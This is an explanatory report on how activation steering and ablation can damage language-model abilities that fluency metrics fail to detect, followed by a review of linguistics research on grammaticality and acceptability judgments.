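# Measuring what steering and ablation cost a language model beyond fluency

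## Steering, ablation and what they can cost

People who want to change a language model's behaviour usually rewrite its instructions or train it further. Steering and ablation instead edit the numbers the model computes as it generates text, without changing its trained weights. Steering adds something to those numbers to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and ablation removes something from them. Researchers use them to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, to change its tone, and to find out what different parts of a network do.

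Steering and ablation can both damage abilities they were not meant to change. A model steered towards a warmer tone might also make more arithmetic mistakes. Many studies look for such damage by rating how fluent or coherent the output is, which is a weak check because a wrong answer can be well written.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the studies below use, has 32 layers. The model keeps a vector for every token, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer updates it. Attention heads update the vector with information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons transform the vector at a single position. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

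Each component adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The input to any component is the sum of the earlier components' outputs (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). An edit at layer 12 therefore enters the input of every later component, including those that have nothing to do with the target behaviour.

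### Making a direction and adding it

Steering needs a direction, meaning a vector that corresponds to the behaviour. The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts that differ in that behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety. They run safe prompts and malicious prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract:

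v = (mean activation on safe prompts) − (mean activation on malicious prompts)

Averaging cancels most of the variation within each set and leaves the differences between the two sets. If the safe prompts are also longer or more formal, v will include those differences too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reduces this problem by using each prompt twice, once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with an answer that opposes it.

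The method used to find a direction may matter less than one would expect. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used template film reviews to look for a direction in GPT-2 small that separates positive from negative sentiment. The difference-of-means direction was almost identical to the one from a trained classifier, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

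Steering then adds a multiple of the direction to the activation h:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the steering strength. For example, with a two-number activation h = (3, 4) and the direction d = (1, 0) in place of v, α = 2 gives (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4), and α = −2 gives (1, 4).

The steering changes only the first number, but transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard length before each component uses it. At length 1, the original vector is (0.60, 0.80) and the steered one is (0.78, 0.62). The next component therefore receives a second number that is more than a fifth smaller than it would have been without steering.

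α alone is also a poor measure of how strongly a model has been steered, because directions and activations differ in length from layer to layer. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of activations at that layer. In the toy case, h has length 5 and the added vector has length 2, so the ratio is 0.4.

### Removing a direction, a feature or a component

To ablate a direction, one measures how much of it the activation contains and subtracts that amount:

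h' = h − (h·d)d

Here d has length 1 and h·d is the dot product. With h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so the result is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Steering by −3 gives the same result for this token. For a token at (1, 4), steering by −3 overshoots to (−2, 4), while ablation again gives (0, 4). *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies the subtraction at every layer and every token position, so that later components cannot add the direction back.

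Ablating a direction can greatly reduce accuracy on a task that depends on it. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the ablation may have removed very little information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y). Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, y), which still contains the fact. Jiang tested this on small sequence models by training a new classifier on the ablated activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

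A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and its weight measures how active it is on the current token. Ablating a feature means setting its weight to zero, which subtracts the weight times the feature's direction from the activation. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and a feature with direction (1, 0) has weight 2, ablating the feature leaves (1, 4). The first coordinate doesn't fall to zero because other features can also contribute to it. Researchers can also steer the model by holding the weight at a chosen value, which they call clamping.

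The third kind of ablation removes a whole component, such as an attention head. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of texts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a model to treat an output of zero as neutral. Suppose a head's output is close to (6, 1) on every input, with small variations that carry the useful information. Later components developed during training with that constant always present. Mean ablation removes only the variations, whereas zero ablation also removes the constant, so the later components receive inputs unlike any they had in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out the distinction between the two methods formally.

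Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can make later components treat the input as a different one or as incoherent. To estimate how much each contributes, Li and Janson searched for the constant that hurt GPT-2 small the least when it replaced a component's output. Their test prompts mention two people and stop where the model has to name the one who receives something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused and 33.0% of the loss that the mean caused. No constant carries information about the input, so roughly nine-tenths of the damage from zero, and about two-thirds of the damage from the mean, came from the replacement value itself.

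That figure may overstate the problem for newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on a grammar test, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often lie well away from zero. Someone who plans to use the ablated model should count both harms, since users will experience both, but only the harm from deletion can support the claim that an ability needed the component.

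### Capability cost

The capability cost of an intervention is the original model's score minus the altered model's score on the same items, for an ability the intervention was not meant to change. If the original model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and the steered model answers 138, the cost is 6 percentage points. A negative cost is an improvement. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define side effects this way in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, after reversing any measure on which a high score is bad, such as the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

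Using the same items keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. But subtracting one score from the other gives only the net change. A loss of 12 correct answers could mean that 12 answers became wrong, or that 30 became wrong and 18 became right.

The measured damage from an intervention also depends on the test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads that matter most for mathematics. Zeroing five of its 1,024 heads cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered the average over four general multiple-choice benchmarks by only 1.0. The drop on GSM8K was intended, since mathematics was the target. But anyone who removed the same five heads for another reason and checked only the general benchmarks would report a loss of one point.

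### Three outcomes

Sometimes the text breaks down so clearly that a reader can notice without a benchmark. Bair and colleagues found that removing one head in the second layer of the same model had this effect. On mathematics problems the model often repeated one sentence of its working, and on one set of programming tasks it returned the same prime-number function whatever the question.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that selects and adjusts features automatically, on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 14 target behaviours. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Coherence, which a judge model rated out of 5, fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on the smaller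 model and from 4.95 to 3.89 on the larger. A coherence check would therefore have caught this intervention, but it would have been a poor guide to whether individual answers were correct. The correlation between a response's coherence and its correctness was about 0.30 on both models, so coherence explained only about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

The second possibility is that the text reads well but the answers are worse. The rest of this report is about how to measure that hidden loss. The clearest example comes from Raj, who steered four models on seven behaviours in both directions, for 56 conditions in all. He chose each steering strength to keep losses on three benchmarks, including MMLU, within 3 points. He then tested the models on GSM8K, which he had not used to choose the strengths, and accuracy was down by 10.24 points on average. Because Raj chose the strengths using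 ability tests rather than a fluency score, this is evidence that one ability can fall while others hold. A fluency score seems unlikely to have protected arithmetic any better.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their form, regardless of content. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed little at the preferred steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and worsened markedly only from 0.8. Performance on factual tasks dropped sharply as steering suppressed the content. This drop counts as a hidden cost only if it also appears at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6, where perplexity would not reveal it.

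Sometimes an intervention causes no measurable change, but this is only weak evidence that it is harmless. In 42 of Raj's 56 conditions, the confidence interval for the change in GSM8K score included zero. Each condition used only 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points, and a true loss of 5 points is about three questions, which chance variation could easily hide. Those 42 interventions may include both harmless and harmful ones. Telling them apart requires more questions and a loss budget, meaning the largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance.

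### Why the usual way of choosing strength hides the loss

Steering must be strong enough to produce the behaviour without making the model incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. As the coefficient increased, the target trait grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the top of the range.

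In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region of the space of possible vectors, and that the later layers learned to handle only that region. Steering moves an activation along a straight line that eventually leaves the region, which would explain why strong steering makes answers worse. In their experiments, utility (their term for the tendency to produce a coherent, relevant answer in the right format) was highest at or near zero steering strength and declined in both directions. The region is still a hypothesis, though curves derived from it fit their measurements closely.

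Researchers increase the steering strength step by step and usually decide where to stop based on text quality. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) automates this choice with a binary search between 0 and 10, moving higher if average coherence at the midpoint is above a target and lower otherwise. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers story prose between calm and storm, keeps only settings that average above 2.5 on a judge model's coherence scale. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity and repetition get sharply worse just past the selected strength.

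Suppose the model's text stays coherent up to a steering strength of 6, but its arithmetic starts to get worse at 3. The binary search will end near 6 because it doesn't test arithmetic. Any ability that starts to degrade at a lower strength than coherence does will be damaged at the chosen setting, and the search won't detect the damage.

Composite scores share the weakness. Yang and colleagues select one strength per method with a formula from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark. A judge model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the target concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the score is their harmonic mean:

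score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Clumsy prose that lowers one rating from 2 to 1 reduces a perfect score of 2 to 1.5. But a fluent, relevant response that expresses the concept still scores 2 if it gets the sum wrong. Yang and colleagues test knowledge and mathematics separately, across the whole range of steering strengths, so they can detect losses that the formula leaves out. According to them, AxBench itself checked only instruction following and fluency.

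Adding a benchmark to the stopping rule protects the abilities it measures, but Raj's GSM8K result shows how much other abilities can still decline. The steering directions themselves also don't reliably indicate which abilities to protect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so that steering one behaviour could amplify a second while steering the second suppressed the first. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects.

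## How fluency is scored in steering studies

Researchers who steer models usually score fluency in one of two ways. Some run the steered model's output through a small classifier trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Others use a second language model, called a judge, to score it.

### A classifier trained on textbook sentences

The classifier is trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* to test how much grammar neural networks learn. CoLA contains 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including several syntax textbooks. Linguists invent such sentences to argue a point about grammar, and they mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable based on their own judgment or that of other native speakers. CoLA uses those marks as its labels where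 possible. For example, it labels "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" acceptable and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" unacceptable. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable.

Warstadt and colleagues excluded sentences from CoLA that sound wrong only to someone with unrelated knowledge of the world, such as "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", which is odd because a fall doesn't take that long. They kept sentences that break a rule about what a verb can apply to, such as "Kim persuaded it to rain". A classifier trained on CoLA is therefore not trained to reject a well-formed sentence because it is implausible or false.

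The labels are also somewhat noisy. Five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority verdict matched the CoLA label 87% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of the disagreement to errors in scanning the source texts, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. A classifier with about 87% accuracy would therefore match the labels about as often as the students' majority verdict did.

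CoLA keeps six of its 23 sources out of the training set to test how well a classifier handles unfamiliar material. In *RoMe*, Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier based on the language model BERT that correctly labelled 80.6% of the test sentences from those six sources. Labelling every sentence acceptable would be right about 69% of the time. The classifier scored about 12 points above that baseline and about 6 points below the students, although the students judged a different sample. RoBERTa-large, a later model that some steering studies use instead, may do better.

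The fluency classifier comes from research on style transfer, where the task is to rewrite a sentence in another style without changing its meaning. A system can make a sentence look formal by stuffing it with formal words, so researchers need a separate check that the result is still good English. Steering has the same problem. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) credit the style-transfer literature for their fluency measure, and the name of the classifier they downloaded refers to a 2020 style-transfer paper by Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, and Blas, Jia and Ferrara normally count a text as fluent at 0.95 or above.

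Rony and colleagues used their classifier as one of three inputs to an overall quality score. The other two compare the text's meaning and sentence structure with those of a reference sentence, so a grammatical sentence with the wrong content can still get a lower score. Open-ended steering experiments rarely have a reference sentence, and a researcher who keeps only the classifier's acceptability score loses the check on content.

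### A judge model that rates from 0 to 2

The fluency rating in the composite score described earlier comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), where the judge rates answers of up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as their judge.

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) includes a fluency prompt modelled on AxBench's. The judge sees the opening of a sentence and the model's continuation, but rates only the continuation. It first describes any unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors or repetition, and then gives a score from 0 to 2. A 0 means the text is highly unnatural, for instance incomprehensible or repetitive. A 1 means it is somewhat fluent but has noticeable errors, and a 2 means it is almost perfect.

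Under the same prompt, the judge must disregard relevance, informativeness and coherence with the wider context. This is reasonable if other tests cover those qualities, because a score that combines several qualities is hard to interpret. But it means "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should get the full 2 despite the error.

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a fluency score can miss much of the damage steering does. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they tested a method that learns its steering direction and adjusts the strength from token to token. It lowered fluency by only 0.07 points out of 2 but relevance to the instruction by 0.48. Steering with a simple difference of means lowered both by about 0.26. Someone checking only fluency would have had some concern about the simple method and almost none about the learned one, even though the learned one reduced relevance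 more.

### How far to trust the judge

A judge model doesn't always give the same text the same rating. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the same 250 texts three times, with its sampling temperature at zero to keep random variation low, and the ratings matched 87.6% of the time. Random disagreements of this size would mostly cancel out in an average over 250 texts, but they make any single rating unreliable. The figure also measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that gave every text a 2 would score 100%.

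Two judges can rank texts similarly but give them different scores. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score steered text from 72 combinations of model, concept and steering method. The correlation between the two judges was 0.84, but the average score was 0.22 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 from Gemini. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was only 0.23 on the raw scores. It rose to 0.85 after Jafari and colleagues put both judges' scores on a common scale.

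Their scores combine coherence with how well the text expresses the concept, so this is only indirect evidence about fluency ratings. Still, because judges differ in severity, a fixed cutoff such as "keep every setting that averages above 1.5" could accept a setting under one judge and reject it under another. It's safer to have one judge rate both the steered and the unsteered text and to report the difference.

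Neither of these checks involved human readers. Two models could agree closely because they share a bias, such as overrating polished but empty prose. To rule that out, a study would need people to rate a sample of its own steered texts. The sample should include some texts near the steering strength where the writing begins to fail, because agreement on obviously fine or obviously broken texts is weak evidence of agreement on borderline ones.

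### Fluency can collapse while benchmark scores hold

Goyal and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B produce less toxic text, using sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into features. To find the relevant features, they fed in a sequence of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features activated, and discarded by hand those unrelated to toxicity. They then either ablated the features or steered against them, at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 times each feature's highest recorded activation. Each model wrote 20-token continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and an automatic detector scored the continuations for toxicity.

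The study used a judge to score fluency because perplexity can be high on its prompts regardless of the intervention. Ablation reduced toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, on a scale from 0 to 1, with only a moderate effect on fluency. Steering every token reduced toxicity more. In GPT-2, steering with one feature brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But when every token was steered at a strength of 1.5 or more, almost all of GPT-2's output was incoherent, so its lowest toxicity scores came from unusable text. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same in most settings.

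Goyal and colleagues also ran both models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding and everyday reasoning, comparing the unmodified models with ablated ones and with models steered at the highest strength, 2.5. Most differences were within the margin of error. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and about 2% for Gemma on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that the models' knowledge and abilities were intact, and that GPT-2's text degraded because the steered model had trouble picking suitable replacement words.

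That conclusion seems too broad. The benchmarks ask a model to choose between given answers, so a model can do well on them without writing a single coherent sentence. None of them requires several steps of written working, where one bad token can spoil everything after it. GPT-2 small is also a weak model, and on any benchmark where it was already close to guessing, its score could not fall much. The results do show that a model can lose fluency while keeping most of its benchmark accuracy, which is the reverse of the usual concern. At a strength where GPT-2 could hardly produce a readable sentence, its benchmark scores had barely dropped.

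### When the fluency score sets the strength

Blas and colleagues used the fluency score to decide how strongly to steer. They steered 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. The models answered questions about what they would do in a given situation. Each answer began with "I would" and continued for at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words.

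For each direction and layer, they raised the steering strength in whole steps and scored the answers with the CoLA classifier. The search stopped as soon as any one of these conditions held:

- The mean fluency score fell below 95% of the unsteered model's mean.
- More than 5% of the answers scored below 90% of that mean.
- The answers to both the open questions and a multiple-choice personality test repeated word for word for three consecutive steps.

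If the unsteered model's fluency score averages 0.98, the search stops when the steered average drops below 0.931 or more than 5% of answers score below 0.882. Blas and colleagues set these thresholds by looking at where fluency began to decay. They then chose the passing strength with the largest effect on the trait.

This procedure tends to select strong interventions. The study measures steering strength in units of half the distance between the model's average activation on statements that express a trait and its average on statements that express the opposite. For conscientiousness in Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the strongest setting at which answers still counted as fluent was 9 units in either direction, or 4.5 times the distance between the two averages.

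At the selected settings, steering changed personality more than a well-known prompting method did in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Blas and colleagues also report that their steering had negligible effects on fluency. They tested 13 of the models at ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and the chosen one, and 32 of about 1,300 settings were not fluent. The selection rule made a low number likely, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. The chosen strength had already passed a fluency test, and the other nine were weaker.

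Blas and colleagues state that they did not examine how the steering affects other tasks, and they leave this to future work. Their study therefore provides no evidence on whether the steering reduces the model's capabilities.

### The *Finding Nemo* essay

Blas and colleagues illustrate the difference between fluency and accuracy with a longer text. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short essay on *Finding Nemo*, the animated film in which a clownfish named Marlin crosses the ocean to rescue his son. As the model wrote, they steered it first towards conformity to feminine norms, then towards sadism, and finally towards conformity to masculine norms.

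The essay reads mostly smoothly but gets the film badly wrong. It describes Marlin as "a master of manipulation and control" who enjoys his son's suffering, which might count as a success because sadism was the target behaviour in that passage. The target behaviour doesn't explain the other mistakes. "A fish who is a diver" rescues Marlin, and the essay later calls him Martin. The paper presents the essay as an example of flexible and fluent steering.

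A CoLA classifier would probably give a lower score to one sentence, in which Marlin must go about "rescuing his son and bring him back home". The phrase about the diving fish is grammatical, so it should not lower the score. If the classifier scored each sentence separately, the change of name could not affect the result. A judge following the fluency prompt in *Breaking Bad Tokens* should not penalize the false plot either.

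The essay alone doesn't prove that steering caused the errors, because Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly small model and might garble the plot without steering. To measure steering's effect on accuracy, one would collect several essays from the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and count the factual errors in each set. Blas and colleagues had to adjust the steering strength slightly by hand to keep texts of this kind fluent, so the settings their search found for 50-word answers did not always work for longer ones.

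### Single sentences and long answers

CoLA is a poor match for the text that steered models produce. Its examples are single sentences, each built to isolate one point of grammar, and an unacceptable one usually has a single identifiable fault. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced rare words and completed fragments so that every example would be a full sentence. A chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and include lists, code or equations. Its faults are often repetition, drift from the topic or a contradiction between two sentences that are fine on their own.

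One way to score a long answer is to give the classifier the whole text, but text that long is unlike anything in its training data. Another is to score each sentence and take the average, but this can hide a local failure. If 29 sentences score 0.99 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.96, which would pass the first of the stopping conditions above. Averaging also gives full marks to an answer that repeats the same correct sentence thirty times. Reporting the lowest sentence score would help detect the isolated failure, and counting repeated phrases would help detect the repetition.

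A judge model handles paragraphs better, and its prompt can mention repetition. But it can only rate the text it receives. The 20-token continuations in the detoxification study are often shorter than one sentence, and even 128 tokens may be too few for errors to appear in a long calculation or argument. A fluency result for short answers should not count as evidence about long ones, particularly when the steering acts on every token and early mistakes become part of the model's input.

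### The case for scoring fluency

The main attraction of these scores is that a small classifier can produce them cheaply on the researcher's own hardware. The search by Blas and colleagues covered every layer, five traits, two directions, six ways of making the steering vector and four settings for how often to apply it. For a model with 32 layers, that comes to 7,680 separate searches, each with new answers at every steering strength. Running a full set of ability tests at each step would be impractical, and paying for a leading commercial model to judge every answer would be expensive.

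The classifier's scores are also repeatable. Anyone who downloads the same version can rescore the same text and should get the same number, whereas a company may change or withdraw the model behind a judge. Both instruments are good at detecting failures that make a model plainly unusable. In the detoxification study, the judge's scores revealed the collapse of GPT-2's writing when scores on seven benchmarks had barely changed. A sensible procedure is to use fluency scores to discard the settings that produce broken text, then run the ability tests, which take more resources, only on the settings that remain.

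## What acceptability judgments capture and what they leave out

A fluency classifier trained on CoLA learns from the judgments of linguists and other native speakers, so what it can detect depends on what people respond to when they judge a sentence. Linguists have studied these responses closely because such judgments are their main evidence about grammar.

### Grammaticality and acceptability

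In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished grammaticality from acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of a language allow it, and acceptable to the extent that it sounds good to a speaker. Grammaticality depends only on the sentence and the grammar. "The children is here" breaks a rule of Standard English but follows the rules of Belfast English, as Leivada and Westergaard (2020) note in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*. Acceptability also depends on the person reading or listening, because it is that person's response to the sentence.

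Nobody can observe grammaticality directly. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, compare acceptability to loudness or pain, which researchers can study only by asking people to report what they perceive. Linguists infer the grammar from these reports, but other factors also affect what people report. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, name implausible meaning and processing difficulty as two reasons a grammatical sentence may sound bad or an ungrammatical one may sound fine.

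### How experiments collect judgments

The simplest way to collect acceptability judgments is forced choice, in which raters read two sentences and pick the more acceptable one. Raters can also judge a single sentence by answering yes or no, or by placing it on a scale, often from 1 to 7. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter assigns a reference sentence a value such as 100, and raters should give 200 to a sentence that sounds twice as good.

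Magnitude estimation asks people to judge one sentence as, say, 1.5 times as acceptable as another. It was meant to fix a weakness of rating scales, where the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5, but Sprouse found that people could not make such ratio judgments. Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, says that later work refuted most or all of the method's claimed advantages.

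Forced choice is the most sensitive method for finding a difference. According to Schütze and Sprouse, 11 raters giving one judgment per condition are enough for an 80% chance of detecting each of 95% of a set of textbook contrasts. Magnitude estimation needs 35 raters. But forced choice doesn't show where the two sentences stand on the overall scale. Raters might prefer a steered answer to an unsteered one when both are poor.

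Experimenters usually tell raters to ignore whether a sentence is true, plausible or likely to come up in conversation. They also avoid asking whether it is understandable, because people easily understand ungrammatical sentences such as "What did he wanted?" The instructions in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs* (Juzek and Häussler, 2020) give "Jack did his job goodly" as an example of a sentence that makes sense but should get a low rating, and "The storm intentionally broke the window" as one that is odd but should get a high rating. Such instructions are designed to keep errors of content from affecting the ratings.

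A sentence may sound bad because of one unlucky word, so Schütze and Sprouse recommend writing eight or more versions of each construction with different words. Each rater sees only one version from each related set. Experimenters also mix in unrelated filler sentences to hide the purpose of the study and encourage raters to use the whole scale. They usually standardize the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This makes a rater who gives only ratings from 5 to 7 comparable with one who uses the full range.

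The same precautions make sense when people rate steered text. If every text in a batch comes from a strongly steered model, raters may start giving high scores to the least broken ones. Mixing in unlabeled, unsteered answers to the same prompts gives raters a stable point of comparison.

### How well raters agree with linguists

Linguists often rely on their own judgments and those of a few colleagues. To check that practice, Sprouse and Almeida tested 469 judgments from a syntax textbook on 440 people without training in linguistics. Schütze and Sprouse report that at most 2% failed to replicate. In a later comparison of 150 sentence pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, raters preferred the same sentence as the linguists in 95% of pairs.

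Agreement is weaker for sentences judged one at a time. Juzek and Häussler took 100 sentences from the same journal, half of which the linguists had marked as bad, and collected ratings from 111 people. For 20 of the sentences, the average rating fell on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the linguists' verdict. Standardizing the ratings reduced this to 15. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.457.

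The two results are compatible. The sentences in a pair share most of their words and are similarly difficult, so comparing them isolates the grammatical fault. When a sentence is rated alone, all its other features also affect the rating. A classifier or judge model usually scores the fluency of each output separately, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how accurate a fluency score could be.

### Sentences that separate the two properties

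Chomsky's best-known example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but makes no sense. Speakers consistently prefer it to scrambled versions such as "ideas furiously sleep green colorless", according to *degrees of grammaticality* (2015), a linguistics blog post. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) tested this preference on all 120 orders of the five words, pairing every order with every other and collecting four forced choices for each pair. Only three orders beat the original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously", and all three also read as well-formed English.

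So raters respond to form even without a sensible meaning to guide them. Leivada and Westergaard still class the sentence as unacceptable, because people struggle to give it a coherent meaning, although a suitable context can improve it. Sprouse and colleagues' forced-choice results can't settle how acceptable it is, since they only rank sentences. The example suggests that extreme nonsense can lower a rating even when the grammar is perfect.

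"More people have been to Russia than I have" has the opposite problem. It sounds normal, but "more people" has to be compared with another number of people, and "I have" doesn't supply one. The fault is obvious in the full version, "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia". Linguists call this a comparative illusion.

In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) had 494 native speakers rate the naturalness of such sentences from 1 to 7. Sentences ending in "than I have" scored as well as correct controls such as "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". Those controls are slightly clumsy and scored lower than the study's other controls, so matching them is a fairly low standard. Sentences ending in "than the teacher has" scored far below their own controls.

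Zhang and colleagues explain the ratings by the way readers deal with errors. A reader who assumes that the speaker may have made a slip looks for a sentence that the speaker probably meant:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone would say the intended sentence. The second is the probability that a slip would turn it into the sentence the reader saw. For example, "People have been to Russia more than I have" is sensible, and moving "more" to the front produces the illusion "More people have been to Russia than I have." In a separate task, people edited the faulty sentences into natural ones. The more edits a sentence needed, the further its rating tended to fall below its controls (correlation 0.49). If readers repair a sentence without noticing, their ratings partly reflect the repaired version and may hide a fault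 in the original.

Readers can also fail to notice a missing verb. In "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack", the clinic had hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is ungrammatical because it has no verb for what the nurse did to the doctor, but Leivada and Westergaard report that sentences of this type get high ratings. The usual explanation is that three unfinished clauses overload memory, so the reader loses track of one and doesn't expect its verb.

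The size of this effect is uncertain. In one experiment that Juzek and Häussler describe, raters scored a sentence with a missing verb higher than its complete counterpart. An earlier experiment found no difference on a rating scale, perhaps because the experiment was too small. Schütze and Sprouse cite an estimate that magnitude estimation needs at least 78 raters, giving one judgment each, to detect the effect with 80% power. Even if the true difference is zero, raters do not penalize a serious error.

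The complete version of such a sentence may sound bad even though it is grammatical. Most people reject "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", although it follows the same rules as "The rat the cat killed ate the malt". Juzek and Häussler note that people accept these sentences more readily in writing than in speech. This suggests that the problem is processing difficulty, since the grammar is the same in speech and writing but a reader can reread the sentence. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is also grammatical, with "dog" as a verb meaning "follow". It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", but the repetition makes it almost impossible to understand.

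### Do people who accept the illusion understand it?

The comparative illusion has caused a dispute about what a high rating means. The linguist Tim Hunter argues that people who accept such a sentence haven't found a meaning for it. When asked which meaning they have in mind, "people are stumped", he writes. He suggests that they start looking for a meaning, get close enough to feel sure one exists, and accept the sentence before finding it.

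Leivada and Westergaard disagree. In their work, most people who accepted the sentence could say what they took it to mean, commonly that more people than just the speaker have been to Russia, or that people have been there more often than the speaker. They add that those who seem stumped may have had a meaning in mind and then noticed the fault as they tried to put it into words.

This reply is plausible, but asking people for a paraphrase may prompt them to construct a meaning they didn't have in mind when they gave the rating. The editing task in Zhang and colleagues' study has a similar limitation. About 83% of the edits gave the sentence a plausible meaning, and at least half turned it into a comparison of how often something happened. But participants had been told that the sentences were unnatural and reminded that "more" can compare either frequencies or numbers of individuals. The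 edits therefore show that most people can find a sensible repair when they look for one.

The link between the number of edits and the ratings is better evidence for Leivada and Westergaard, because the ratings came from people who hadn't been asked to repair anything. It suggests that possible repairs affect how natural a sentence sounds. Hunter could reply that an easy repair makes people confident that a meaning exists. The evidence seems to rule out the view that raters ignore meaning, but it doesn't show that each rater had settled on a particular meaning. Raters who gave the same rating may also have settled on different meanings.

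The dispute rests on the difference between asking whether a string of words is acceptable and asking whether it is acceptable with a particular meaning. Suppose someone asks a steered model to simplify the instruction "The tablets must precede food", and it writes "Take the tablets after meals". The answer is perfectly acceptable as a string, but it is wrong as a simplification because it reverses the order. A fluency score measures only whether the string is acceptable, but the person taking the tablets needs the instruction to keep its meaning.

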